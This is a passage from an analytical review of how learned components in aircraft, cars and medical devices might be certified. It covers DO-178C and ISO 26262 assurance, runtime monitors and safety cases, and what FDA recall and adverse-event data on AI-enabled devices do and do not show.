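If the faults in learned components are ordinary design faults, developers should be able to get some of these components approved under current standards. Dmitriev and colleagues tried to show this on paper for Level D, the lowest aviation level that has objectives to meet. They placed training in system design, before the software process starts, so the software team receives the trained network as a design and writes code to implement it. The network replaces what DO-178C calls low-level requirements, the detailed ones that programmers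 work from. Dmitriev and colleagues borrowed this arrangement from DO-331, a supplement to DO-178C for software designed as executable models.

They then applied the plan to a hypothetical product in *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*. The product uses a camera and a network to find airport signs during taxiing and reads them aloud to the pilot, who can still see them. The data were 500 flight simulator images, 30% of which were kept for testing, and about 50 frames from sources such as YouTube cockpit videos. The network had to find at least 95% of the signs, a threshold the team chose arbitrarily, and it found more than 99%.

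| Level D objective | What Dmitriev and colleagues did | Met as written? |
|---|---|---|
| Develop high-level requirements | Wrote them as text and counted the training images as part of them | Reinterpreted |
| Requirements are accurate and consistent | Had colleagues review the text and the images | Yes for the text; reinterpreted for the images |
| Requirements comply with and trace to system requirements | Used one set of requirements for both, as DO-331 allows, and checked the images against it | Reinterpreted |
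| Program complies with the requirements | Ran the test images | Yes, with a percentage as the pass mark |
| Program copes with abnormal inputs | Tested poor light, poor visibility and objects with text that were not signs | Yes, with a percentage as the pass mark |
| Tests cover every high-level requirement | Sorted test images into folders by requirement and had colleagues review them | Yes |
| Program loads and runs on the aircraft's computer | Left this to conventional methods | Yes in principle; not tried |
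| Parameter data file is correct and complete | Did not store the weights as a parameter data item | Set aside |

Planning, quality assurance and version control needed little change. The test result is weaker than the 99% score suggests. When the network fell short on test images, the team examined the failures, corrected the data and retrained the network until it passed, so the final score is not an independent check. The main test also measured only the share of real signs the network found, so false alarms did not lower the score.

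Level D was achievable because it has no objectives for low-level requirements, source code or structural coverage, so an applicant never has to explain what is inside the network. Those objectives begin to apply at Level C, and the team found no way to trace weights to requirements, to review the network for accuracy and consistency, or to show that tests cover everything it expresses. They could meet the structural coverage objectives, but the result would mean little. Their ideas for going beyond Level D included pairing dissimilar components so that each needs only Level D, and monitoring in flight for neurons that go outside their normal range.

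The same sign-reading network would need Level C if it could apply the brakes, and Level B or A if it steered an aircraft with no pilot. The network and its mistakes would be the same in all three products. Approval at Level D therefore shows that a standard can accept a learned component when it requires little information about any component's design. The agreement between the FAA and Collins Aerospace on a cruising-altitude network was also for a low level.

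Others have added requirements even at Level D. *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications* (Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) keeps DO-178C as a base and adds one layer of checks for the data and model and another for the people who use the model. It combines the results for the learned component into a weighted score out of 100 and treats anything below 60 as insufficient. With a weighted score, good record-keeping can make up for weak performance, whereas DO-178C requires an applicant to meet every objective for the level. In the paper's trial on a network that identifies vehicles from surveillance aircraft, accuracy fell with noise and changing surroundings, and later monitoring found vehicles and conditions missing from the training data.

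*Certifiability analysis of machine learning systems for low-risk automotive applications* (Vasudevan, Abdullatif and Kabir, 2024) starts from the more pessimistic premise that existing certification methods cannot fully certify learned components, because the criteria predate machine learning. It analyses ISO 26262 for low-risk uses and calls for new or adapted methods. A function graded QM falls outside the safety grades, so it avoids the problem.

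Radlak, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues (2020), in *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262*, prefer extending ISO 26262 to writing a new standard. ISO 26262 already requires a company to produce each listed document or argue why it is unnecessary, and it often names a test method without defining it, so documents on data sets and labelling could be added. Borg, Englund and colleagues (2018), in *Safely Entering the Deep*, note that the standard already exempts model-based development from some process requirements, which is a precedent for exempting learned components. However, Radlak and colleagues do not set minimum performance levels, and they point out that counting how many existing methods apply does not measure how well those methods catch new failures. CARIAD, Volkswagen's software company, finds a similar gap in the newer ISO/PAS 8800, which does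 not define how an AI system should reach a given automotive safety integrity level (ASIL).

### Finding and rewriting the requirement

Under Dmitriev and colleagues' arrangement, the network is the low-level requirement, so, oddly, a network that misses a sign is a wrong requirement that the programmers implemented correctly. This nominally puts it in the same class as the Ariane 5 and MCAS failures.

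The resemblance is weaker when someone tries to correct the requirement. The Inquiry Board read the memory of the recovered units, reproduced the error in simulation and found that the requirements had left out Ariane 5's trajectory. It also found that a ground test using that trajectory would have exposed the fault before launch. Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and to stop working when they disagree. Each correction can be stated in one sentence, and engineers can check that the new software meets it.

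The sign reader's written requirement, to detect signs, was correct from the start. When the network failed on test images, the most common causes were too few training images for some condition and imprecise labels in the simulated data. These closely resemble two faults in conventional software, an omitted requirement and an error in a data file. But the team could not write the missing rule into the network. They could add images, retrain it and measure the new score, but retraining can disturb behaviour that was already correct.

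Conventional failures look easier to foresee in hindsight than they were. In 2007 the computers of F-22 fighters crashed when the aircraft crossed the International Date Line. Prokop doubts that anyone would have written a requirement about the date line in advance, and suggests that a realistic test flight might have been a better way to find the problem. The historical argument is persuasive about the work before release, when the engineers of a fighter and of a sign-reading network both have to search for situations that nobody has thought of. After the failure, though, the fighter's engineers knew that crossing the date line had caused it. If a network misses a sign that closely resembles hundreds of correctly labelled training images, its developers may not be able to state a comparable cause.

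## The case for judging the whole system instead of the component

A third position is that a company should make its safety claim about the whole system rather than the network. Its supporters assume that a learned component will sometimes be wrong, perhaps for reasons nobody can state, and they ask what the rest of the aircraft or car does when that happens. Their approach does not depend on finding the cause of the error.

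Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, describe judging the whole system as "safe use of AI", in contrast to "safe AI". They argue that engineers can assure conventional software because they know exactly how it works. Since nobody knows exactly how a neural network works, engineers should treat it as an untrusted black box and check it from outside while it runs. They think trying to make the network itself trustworthy is intrinsically difficult and typically gives little credible assurance. They also don't accept testing alone, because someone has to know how the system works, how it fails and why it has the properties that safety depends on.

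The idea is older than today's neural networks. Nancy Leveson, whose 1991 list of doubtful assumptions Lutz cites, has long argued that safety is a property of the system and that an accident can happen even when every component does what its designers intended. MCAS fits this description because the danger lay in how the software, the single sensor and the pilots interacted.

Philip Koopman, who works on the safety of automated vehicles, helped write the US standard UL 4600 and *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024). UL 4600 requires the vehicle's overall risk to be acceptable and strongly recommends adding up the individual risks to find it. That total would include the motorway-ramp hazard, which ISO 26262 can leave ungraded because it grades hazards one at a time.

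These researchers disagree about what should follow from judging the whole system. Bloomfield and Rushby would leave the network untrusted and rely on external checks. UL 4600 also calls for evidence about the perception and machine learning inside the vehicle, which brings back part of the "safe AI" approach. Leveson distrusts the written safety arguments that the others recommend, because people whose job is to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is.

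### Handing control to a simpler function

A runtime monitor is a separate component that checks another component's output during use and triggers a safe response when needed. The best-known example is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha first developed for control systems. It pairs a capable controller that nobody can verify with a simple, verifiable one. As *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains, the simple controller only has to keep the system safe or make it safe again, not do the same job as the capable one.

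*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a system with run-time monitoring that Collins Aerospace built for taxiing aircraft. A network estimates the centreline's position from camera images, and the aircraft steers by that estimate.

1. Three conventional programs make their own estimates of the aircraft's distance from the centreline. One adds up GPS velocity readings, one looks for the painted line in camera images, and one adds up acceleration measurements.
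2. A selector chooses the estimate with the highest confidence. It prefers GPS, uses the vision program if GPS is missing or less accurate, and uses acceleration if it has neither.
3. A contingency manager compares the aircraft's position, and the place where it would come to rest if it braked, with the permitted limits. It then orders normal speed, slow or halt.
4. Another monitor checks whether the network's input resembles its training data. If it does, the aircraft can recover from a temporary slow-down or halt.

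An invented example shows why the "slow" command is useful. Suppose the aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centreline. It is 6 metres out, heading away at an angle of 5 degrees, and can brake at 2 metres per second squared. At 10 metres per second it needs 25 metres to stop and drifts another 2.2 metres sideways, which takes it over the limit. At 5 metres per second it needs about 6 metres and drifts only about half a metre, so it stays within the limit. Slowing down early also gives the network time to improve its estimate, so the aircraft makes fewer unnecessary stops on the runway.

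The demonstration used Boeing's Deep Taxi platform, according to Assured Autonomy, a US defence research programme that helped pay for it. Cofer's team deliberately trained one version of the network only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon, and trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. In both cases the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. Two planted defects are not enough to establish a failure rate, but they show that the monitors can work without anyone knowing what is wrong inside the network.

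Structural coverage cannot show that a network does nothing beyond its requirements, and this arrangement also addresses that gap. Cofer accepts that the network may still behave unexpectedly and relies on the monitors to stop that behavior from affecting safety. The team generated the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, with a proof that they are correct. An industry standard for drones, ASTM F3269-17, uses the same approach. Its developers hope the FAA will let companies change the monitored function without having the whole aircraft approved again, which would help a great deal with components that need repeated retraining.

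Taxiing is an easier case because an aircraft that has stopped is usually safe. An aircraft about to land cannot stop, so its fallback has to be a pilot taking over or a climb away from the runway. Some fallbacks are also irreversible. *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes recovery controllers that stay in control until the operation ends, so a single false alarm ends the flight.

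### Safety cases

A monitor deals with the hazards its designers thought of. A company also needs to explain why those are the right hazards and why the remaining risk is small enough. It can do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use. For a car that brakes automatically for pedestrians, the main claim might be that the system makes collisions unlikely on certain roads. The developers would divide this into smaller claims, for example that the car detects pedestrians in time, that the brakes respond, and that the car seldom brakes hard without reason when another vehicle is close behind. Each claim needs its own evidence, so a reader can see where the argument is weak.

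UL 4600 is a voluntary standard built around such an argument. It does not prescribe particular perception tests, but a manufacturer has to support its claim about perception with at least the rates of missed objects and false detections, according to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021), which examined the draft put to a vote. The standard defines "safe" as having an acceptable remaining risk "as defined by the safety case", so the company that writes the argument also has considerable freedom to decide how much risk is acceptable. The standard includes long lists of prompts to make the company consider unusual conditions.

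UL 4600 also requires companies to keep checking the safety case after release, using safety performance indicators, which are measurements from the fleet that can contradict the case's claims. If the case assumes that the cars rarely brake for no reason, the company counts how often they do and takes countermeasures when the number is too high. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) examines how a company could tell whether its indicators cover the whole argument, and proposes further indicators to check the first set. If a car fails to detect a pedestrian who then steps back onto the kerb, its data may contain no sign of the failure for an indicator to count.

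In *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) present the University of York's method for the part of the safety case that concerns the learned component. The method combines reusable patterns of argument with a six-stage development process that produces 34 pieces of evidence.

| AMLAS stage | What the developers do |
|---|---|
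| 1. Scope | Decide what the component contributes to the safety of the whole system |
| 2. Requirements | Turn the system's safety requirements into requirements for the model |
| 3. Data | Specify and collect separate data for development, internal tests and final verification |
| 4. Learning | Train the model and assess it on the internal test data |
| 5. Verification | Test it on data that had no influence on training, or prove properties of it |
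| 6. Deployment | Install it in the system and test the whole in its stated operating conditions |

*Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) notes that the safety requirements in AMLAS always concern the model's performance and robustness. A requirement might limit the share of pedestrians the model misses within a certain distance, or how much that share rises in poor light. These statistical targets, and an argument that meeting them makes the car safe enough, take the place of the missing middle level of the specification.

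Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, applied all six stages to SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system that runs in a simulator, and published both the software and the complete safety case. They chose a minimal operational design domain (the stated conditions in which a system is meant to work), but the safety case was still large. SMIRK includes a check for images unlike its training data. The team tested the whole braking system as well as the network, because testing a model only on stored images misses many safety violations. They conclude that the evidence is sufficient for the learned component within that domain.

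They also describe problems that would affect a real product. Training on simulated images particularly limits the value of the negative examples, which are images without a pedestrian. A simulator contains only the objects that somebody put there, so it probably has few of the odd things that a network might mistake for a person. The team found the scoring of object detectors so unintuitive that they recommend internal training on it. They also needed a formula to choose between trained models. Setting such a formula can look like a technical matter, but it is a safety decision because it determines how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid one missed pedestrian. The network's outputs come without explanations, and the safety case does not cover deliberate attacks.

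SMIRK shows that a team can complete such an argument and let others inspect it. It provides little evidence about real roads, and the team both built the system and judged the evidence sufficient. Most of the AMLAS stages also concern the model itself, so Bloomfield and Rushby could reasonably object that much of the work goes into "safe AI".

### Monitoring perception

The taxiing monitors can use GPS and acceleration because both give a position without recognising anything. A pedestrian detector is much harder to monitor, because the monitor has to find pedestrians itself to catch the ones the network missed. If conventional code could do that reliably, developers would not need the network. If the monitor is another network, it needs assurance too and may fail on the same images.

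Supporters of judging the whole system raise the main objection to it themselves. Cofer asks whether engineers can define monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the learned component. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that a guard for perception may itself have to use AI. They want such guards to differ in design from the systems they check and to be "demonstrably more reliable", but do not explain how a company would show that a guard is more reliable.

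Another taxiing experiment shows the problem. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) paired TaxiNet, a taxiing network, with a learned failure detector and a fallback that slowed the aircraft. In the examples where the detector raised the alarm, the fallback kept the aircraft on the runway when the network alone would have steered it off. But yellow lines on one runway confused the network, and the detector predicted those failures poorly because its training data contained no runway with such lines.

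Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested three monitors for a landing aid that uses a neural network to find the runway in a camera image. They used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were not in the network's training data. An image counted as an error if the network missed the runway, located it too inaccurately or reported one that was not there. The figures below are percentages of all 2,212 images.

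| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 |
| Aircraft's position and angle outside set limits | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 |
| Unusual brightness, colour or detail in the image | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 |
| Unusual values near the network's output | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 |

Together the monitors roughly halve the missed errors, but mostly by rejecting many images. About half of the correct answers they reject come from outside the position limits, where the system should decline to answer anyway. Inside those limits, the network is wrong on 19.6% of images, and on 17.7% of those that remain after the other two monitors have rejected some. A pilot using the aid would lose many correct answers and could trust the rest only slightly more. Dario and colleagues conclude that the loss of availability is too great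 for safety-critical use.

They also artificially degraded the images. With moderate defocus blur, the image monitor missed no errors because it rejected every image. With moderate blur like that of frosted glass, it failed to flag errors in 32.7% of images.

### Different sensors and physical limits

A common reply is to give the monitor a different sensor and an easier task. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) checks a car's learned object detector with lidar, which measures distance with laser beams. On level ground, the points where neighbouring beams land form an almost flat line. An obstacle changes the slope of that line, and a fixed rule marks any change above 10 degrees. The rule does not identify the obstacle, because the car must avoid both pedestrians and crates. This avoids the specification problem, because engineers can specify "solid object at least this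 tall" and prove at what distance the rule will detect it.

That distance then sets a speed limit. A car travelling at speed v, with a delay L before it brakes and a deceleration a, stops within

D = vL + v²/2a

In the team's simulation, the delay was 0.01 seconds, the deceleration was 7.5 metres per second squared, and the obstacle was 0.75 metres high. The lidar rule could guarantee detection from about 21 metres, which gives a maximum speed of 17.71 metres per second, or about 64 km/h. Below that speed, when the researchers made the learned detector miss a stationary vehicle, the outcomes matched those of a car that had braked from the start.

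They also tried the rule on real lidar data from 16 clear-weather scenes, in which 7,565 labelled objects posed a risk of collision. An automatic comparison counted 7,402 of them as detected and 163 as possible misses. The researchers inspected those 163 by hand and attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and 10 to a vehicle that the program had found but split into pieces, which left no real misses. They were judging their own method, but this is still much stronger evidence than the results from the runway monitors.

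The guarantee covers only obstacles that are standing still or moving away, so it leaves out a pedestrian walking into the road. The researchers estimate that haze cuts the lidar's range by a factor of 10 and dense fog by a factor of 100. With the simulated lidar, the formula then gives a maximum speed of about 44 km/h in haze and 13 km/h in dense fog. Extra sensors also cost money, and *TRIM* (2026) notes that they are not always worth it in production vehicles if they are used only for monitoring. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) finds that extra sensors are good at exposing geometric mistakes, but that simple sensor signals cannot adequately check a classification. For example, lidar can detect a road sign but cannot show whether the system misread the speed limit, because signs with different limits have the same shape.

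The lidar monitor has only one response, a full stop, and it may brake for a parked car in the next lane. To reduce these unnecessary stops, *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) lets the monitor use lane positions from the learned system, which safety standards normally prohibit. The paper proves that the original guarantee still holds if the lane detector is correct and independent of the obstacle detector. Independence here means only that neither detector uses the other's output. Both can use the same camera images, so low sun could make them fail together, and the proof does not cover that case. Even conventional programs written by separate teams have shared errors more often than chance would predict.

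Developers can also restrict the operational design domain to exclude the difficult cases. The landing aid was specified for clear daylight, with no rain or fog and a fully visible runway. But its monitor checked only the aircraft's position and angle, because the image data did not record the weather. Something else on board still has to detect fog so that the aid is not used in it. Bansal and colleagues treat that as a separate problem with existing solutions. For a car, each restriction also means more journeys on which it has to slow down, stop or hand control to a person.

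## What medical device recalls show

If learned components fail in a new way, the difference might appear in records of products already in use. Medical devices are a good place to look because US data on their software recalls go back to 1983, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised 1,430 AI-enabled devices by December 2025, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*. Researchers have found some differences between recalls of AI-enabled devices and those of other devices that use software. But the records rarely show whether a learned component was at fault, and some recalls of AI-enabled devices have nothing to do with software.

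### The conventional baseline

Wallace and Kuhn collected 383 software recalls from 1983 to 1997, of devices such as insulin pumps, ultrasound scanners and anaesthesia machines. They worked from short descriptions of each problem and its cause, without access to the manufacturers. Many descriptions gave the cause only as "software error". Wallace and Kuhn could assign a type of fault in 342 cases, but only 109 descriptions gave enough detail to show which conditions triggered the failure.

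| Fault class | Share of 342 faults | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 43% | A condition in one part of a monitor stops its alarm from sounding |
| Calculation | 24% | Wrong constants, rounding errors, overflow |
| Change impact | 6% | An upgrade removes a function that used to work |
| Data | 5% | Wrong units, invalid input, a corrupted database |
| Requirements | 4% | Nobody specified what to do in an exceptional condition |
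| Eight smaller classes | 18% | Timing, missing functions, poor version control |

Logic and calculation faults make up two-thirds of the total, but Wallace and Kuhn warn that many of the logic faults may have been faults in the requirements rather than programmers' mistakes. If a device misbehaves when two readings reach their limits at the same moment, the requirements may have omitted that combination or the programmer may have mishandled it, and a two-sentence description isn't enough to tell which. Wallace and Kuhn classed most such cases as logic faults, so the true share of requirements faults was probably higher than 4%. Lutz, who could trace spacecraft errors back to the human mistakes behind them, found that unrecognised or misunderstood requirements were the main cause. Spacecraft are very different from insulin pumps, but the contrast suggests that the recorded causes depend a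 good deal on how much information the researcher has.

Although none of the failures in this collection caused a death or serious injury, conventional medical software has harmed patients. Fu (2011), in *Trustworthy Medical Device Software*, describes how the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine killed patients with massive overdoses. In another case, an infusion pump's software misread key presses for 20 mL as 200 mL. Fu writes that such problems often begin before anyone writes code, particularly with the requirements and with a failure to consider how people will use the device.

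*Analysis of Safety-Critical Computer Failures in Medical Devices* (Alemzadeh, Iyer and colleagues, 2013) examined recalls from 2006 to 2011. It merged 13,413 records into 5,294 separate recalls, because one faulty part can produce a record for each model that contains it. A keyword search and a manual review then identified 1,210 computer-related recalls, 778 of them due to software. Software therefore accounted for 14.7% of all recalls, up from 6% in Wallace and Kuhn's figures for 1983 to 1991. Devices contained more software in the later period, so the increase need not mean that the software had got worse.

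Alemzadeh and colleagues also sorted the 1,210 recalls by their effect on the device. Wrong calculations and outputs were the largest group, with 335 recalls. The second largest, with 269, was devices that froze, failed to start or otherwise stopped working properly. Wrong outputs were therefore the most common result of computer faults in recalled medical devices before most of today's AI-enabled products existed.

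Manufacturers dealt with 80% of the software recalls by releasing a new version or a patch. This figure would be a poor baseline for comparing repairs, because a remedy recorded as "software update" could be one corrected line of code or a retrained model.

### AI-enabled devices compared with other software

*Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct comparison. It covers devices that the FDA cleared through its 510(k) pathway, in which the manufacturer shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to an existing one. Each recall record has a code for its root cause, based mainly on the manufacturer's own investigation. Chen and colleagues counted these codes for AI-enabled devices, software-related devices and 510(k) devices in general.

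| Cause code | All other 510(k) devices (43,100 recalls) | Software-related devices (9,639 recalls) | AI-enabled devices (162 recalls) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software design | 7% | 32% | 42% |
| Under investigation by firm | 9% | 6% | 23% |
| Device design | 14% | 15% | 8% |
| Process control | 11% | 5% | 7% |
| Process design | 2% | 2% | 7% |
| Nonconforming material or component | 11% | 8% | 1% |
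| Other | 16% | 12% | 1% |

Software design is the most common cause of recalls of AI-enabled devices, accounting for 42%, compared with 32% in the software group. Chen and colleagues conclude that design and development contribute notably more to recalls of AI-enabled devices. They may be right, but they had to select the two groups in different ways, so the ten-point gap is hard to interpret.

The AI group includes every recall, for any reason, of a device on the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices. The FDA has no code that identifies software devices, so the software group came from a search of the recall records for the word "software". An X-ray system could enter this group because its product description mentions software, even if the recall was about a faulty cable. Recalls like that lower the share due to software design. But the search also covered the field that records the cause,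 so every recall with the code "software design" entered automatically, which raises the share. The 32% baseline could therefore be too high or too low.

The same selection makes it impossible to compare recall rates. A device could enter the software group only if it had a recall, but the AI group also includes devices with none, which make up the great majority of the FDA's AI list. The software group averages 3.1 recalls per device (9,639 recalls of 3,071 devices) and the AI group 0.18 (162 recalls of 878 devices), but this 17-fold difference is not evidence that AI-enabled devices are safer.

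The AI group is also small, and its recalls are probably not independent. If they were, chance would typically move the 42% figure by about 4 points, and a gap of 10 points would be fairly strong evidence of a difference. But a later study of almost the same list of devices found an average of three recalls for each device that had any. If recalls come in threes with a shared cause, the 162 recalls provide only about as much information as 54 independent ones. By this rough calculation, the typical error is more than 6 points, and a gap of 10 points could easily be chance.

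The difference in unfinished investigations is larger. Manufacturers were still investigating 37 of the 162 AI recalls, or 23%, against 6% in the software group. The simpler explanation is that most AI-enabled devices are recent, so their recalls are likely to be recent too and manufacturers have had less time to finish. The difference could also mean that engineers have trouble finding the cause, which may suggest that learned components fail in a new way. Comparing how long investigations took for recalls of the same age would help to separate these explanations, but Chen and colleagues do not report that. The open cases also leave the main result uncertain. If all 37 turned out to be software design faults, that cause would account for 65% of the AI recalls.

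### What the cause codes leave out

The codes are a bigger obstacle than the sample size. Chen and colleagues list 42 of them, including separate codes for storage, packaging and missing expiry dates. Six begin with "software" and cover design, design changes, change control, manufacturing, deployment and the environment of use. There is no code for training data or for distribution shift, which is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Several codes mention labelling, but they refer to product labels, not the labels on training images.

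Suppose a program that finds tumours in scans misses many of them at a hospital with a new type of scanner, because its training set had no images from that scanner. The manufacturer would probably record the cause as "software design", as it would if a programmer had typed the wrong constant into a dose calculation. Most of Wallace and Kuhn's fault classes, including logic, calculation and requirements, could also fit in this category. The 42% and 32% figures therefore compare how often two groups of recalls fall into one very broad category, and they would be the same whether the faults inside it were similar or completely different.

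Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the public databases lack detail on software faults and on how an algorithm's performance drifts in real use. They still attribute many recalls of AI-enabled devices to implicit assumptions in algorithm design, such as those behind a dosage calculation or a diagnostic threshold. This is plausible, but the codes cannot confirm it. Programmers of conventional software also make implicit assumptions, as the engineers of Ariane 5 did.

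The codes are more specific about changes to software. Two codes, for software design changes and software change control, account for 7 of the 162 AI recalls (about 4%) and 283 of the 9,639 recalls in the software group (about 3%). If retraining often broke behaviour that used to work, the difference might be larger, but seven recalls are too few to support a conclusion. A manufacturer could also record a badly retrained model under "software design".

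### Recalls for a loose bolt

An AI-enabled device may fail in a part that has nothing to do with AI. The FDA's list covers any device that incorporates a learned function, such as a large scanner in which a network improves the images. A recall of that scanner for a loose bolt would count as a recall of an AI-enabled device. In Chen and colleagues' data, 50 of the 162 recalls are neither coded as software problems nor still under investigation. These include 22 for the design or control of a process and two for mixed-up materials or components.

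*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest evidence that hardware matters. The study covered 903 devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024, 43 of which were recalled. It separated standalone software, such as a program that analyses scans on a hospital computer, from devices that combine software with hardware.

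| Type of device | Devices | Devices with a recall | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone software | 664 | 14 | 2.1% |
| Software and hardware | 239 | 29 | 12.1% |

Devices with hardware make up about a quarter of the list but two-thirds of the recalls. After adjusting for the other features they recorded, Ren and colleagues estimated that devices with hardware were about 4.5 times as likely as those without to have a recall at any given time, with a plausible range from 1.9 to 10.7. Some of the gap may exist because manufacturers fix faults in standalone software with an update and never register a recall. Even so, recall counts for AI-enabled devices probably reflect the reliability of hardware as well as that of learned components.

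A fairer test would compare standalone learned software with standalone conventional software that does a similar job. Only 14 of the recalled products are standalone, so it would be hard to say much about what caused their recalls even if the records were detailed.

Ren and colleagues also looked for reported problems with each device. Of the 31 devices with reported problems in use, such as someone not using the software as the manufacturer expected, 12 had a recall, as did 11 of the 38 with reported software problems. They conclude that deviations in use triggered recalls most often. The data do not quite show this, because a device could have a report about misuse and a recall for some other reason. Their estimate for use problems is also imprecise, ranging from no increase in the chance of a recall to an almost elevenfold increase. Of the 43 devices with a recall, 22 had no matching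 reports in either the FDA's database or the safety notices of 18 European countries.

### Wrong readings and missing clinical studies

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, sorted recalls by what went wrong. Of the 950 AI-enabled devices in their November 2024 data, 60 had been recalled, in a total of 182 recall events. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 events, delay or loss of function for 44, physical hazards for 14 and biochemical hazards for 13.

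Unlike Alemzadeh and colleagues, Lee and colleagues counted each combination of a recall number and a device as one event, so a single fault in software shared by ten products could count ten times. They also found recalls for 17 more devices than Ren and colleagues did, although the two device lists were only three months apart and differed by only 47 devices. AI-enabled devices have no product code of their own, so researchers have to match the device list to the recall records themselves, and may well do so differently.

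Diagnostic or measurement errors make up 60% of these events, while wrong calculations and outputs made up 28% of the earlier computer-related recalls. This difference could come from the types of device involved rather than from learning. Three-quarters of AI-enabled devices are for radiology, where devices often mainly produce an image or a reading. The earlier recalls included many pumps and defibrillators, which can fail by not delivering a drug or a shock. Wrong readings also have causes other than trained models. A glucose meter might give one because of an expired test strip, a worn sensor or an error in a programmed formula.

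About 43% of the recall events came within a year of the device's clearance, roughly twice the rate in an earlier study of all 510(k) devices. Testing before release may have missed faults that ordinary use soon exposed. But the FDA had cleared many of the devices only recently, which raises the share of early recalls because any later ones had not happened yet. Lee and colleagues list the short follow-up for devices cleared after 2022 as a limitation.

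Lee and colleagues' best-known result is that AI devices without reported clinical validation, meaning a test on patients or on patients' past data, had 2.8 times the odds of being recalled (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). They adjusted for company type, clearance period and medical specialty. The 510(k) pathway does not require a trial on patients, and *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* reports that the overwhelming majority of cleared AI-enabled devices have no linked study that follows patients forward to see whether they benefit.

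Tinglong Dai, one of the researchers, told MedTech Dive that the lack of clinical trials was "one of the most important drivers of the recalls", but the study shows only an association. It also found that the odds of a recall were 5.9 times as high if the manufacturer was publicly traded. Being publicly traded does not itself make a device fail, so it must be a proxy for something else. Lee and colleagues suggest investor pressure for faster launches, and the range of products that large companies make may also matter. Missing validation could likewise be partly a proxy for some other difference between the devices.

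Ren and colleagues found a similar pattern in the raw numbers. Recalls affected 2.6% of devices with a clinical study, 7.8% of those without one and 7.2% of those with no information either way. The association was weaker in their full analysis, which included more than 30 features, including hardware. In that analysis, a device with missing information was 1.39 times as likely to have a recall, with a plausible range from 0.84 to 3.52, so there may be no increase. Their method is designed to pull weak associations towards zero, which explains some of the change. A link between validation and recalls is plausible, but its size is uncertain.

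Even a strong link between missing clinical validation and recalls would not establish a difference in kind. It would fit the claim that learned components fail on patients unlike those in their training data, because a clinical study can reveal such failures. But a conventional blood-pressure monitor never tested on patients might also need more recalls. Neither study includes a group of conventional devices, so we can't tell from them whether validation matters more for learned ones.

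A clinical study also may not have covered the right patients. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, the source of Ren and colleagues' device list, found clinical studies for 13 of the 43 recalled devices. One of those studies reported results by sex, and two reported them by age.

### Adverse-event reports

Recalls show what a manufacturer did about a problem, while adverse-event reports describe individual incidents. The FDA collects these reports in a database called MAUDE. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that would likely cause either if they happened again. Hospitals and members of the public also send reports.

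The reports are often too short to identify the cause. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024) reviewed 429 reports about AI-enabled devices. It judged 108 of them (25%) to be potentially related to AI and found too little information to decide about another 148 (35%). The remaining 40% apparently had nothing to do with the AI, so the true share of AI-related incidents could be anywhere from close to zero to about 60%.

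*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Two products, a system that identifies microbes and a home blood glucose meter, accounted for 594 of them. Their manufacturers may be more careful about reporting, so the high counts do not mean that the products are bad. As with recalls, the counts alone do not give a failure rate.

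Most reports on the microbe system concern misidentification. The system compares a sample with a stored set of known profiles, and many of the errors seem to come from gaps in that set. These errors are the closest example in the recall and incident studies of a failure caused by missing examples. They also resemble a missing entry in a look-up table, a fault that conventional software can have. The report doesn't settle which description is better, and the answer depends on how the system uses its profiles.

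Other reports describe problems with causes other than the software. The database contained two deaths, both of people who used the glucose meter, and according to the reports the device was not responsible for either. Some of the meter's reported malfunctions were user errors, such as inserting an expired cartridge of test strips. In 2019, a patient received a false negative from a service that analyses heart scans and later needed urgent treatment. The company traced the error to one of its human analysts, not the software, but the report still counts as an injury associated with an AI-enabled device.

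Basic facts were often missing as well. All 943 reports lacked the location of the event, and 32% lacked the date. The reports omitted whether the person reporting was a health professional in 73% of cases, compared with 43% for medical devices in general. The location matters because a learned component may work well at one hospital and badly at another. Without the location, a researcher cannot see that several failures came from the same place.

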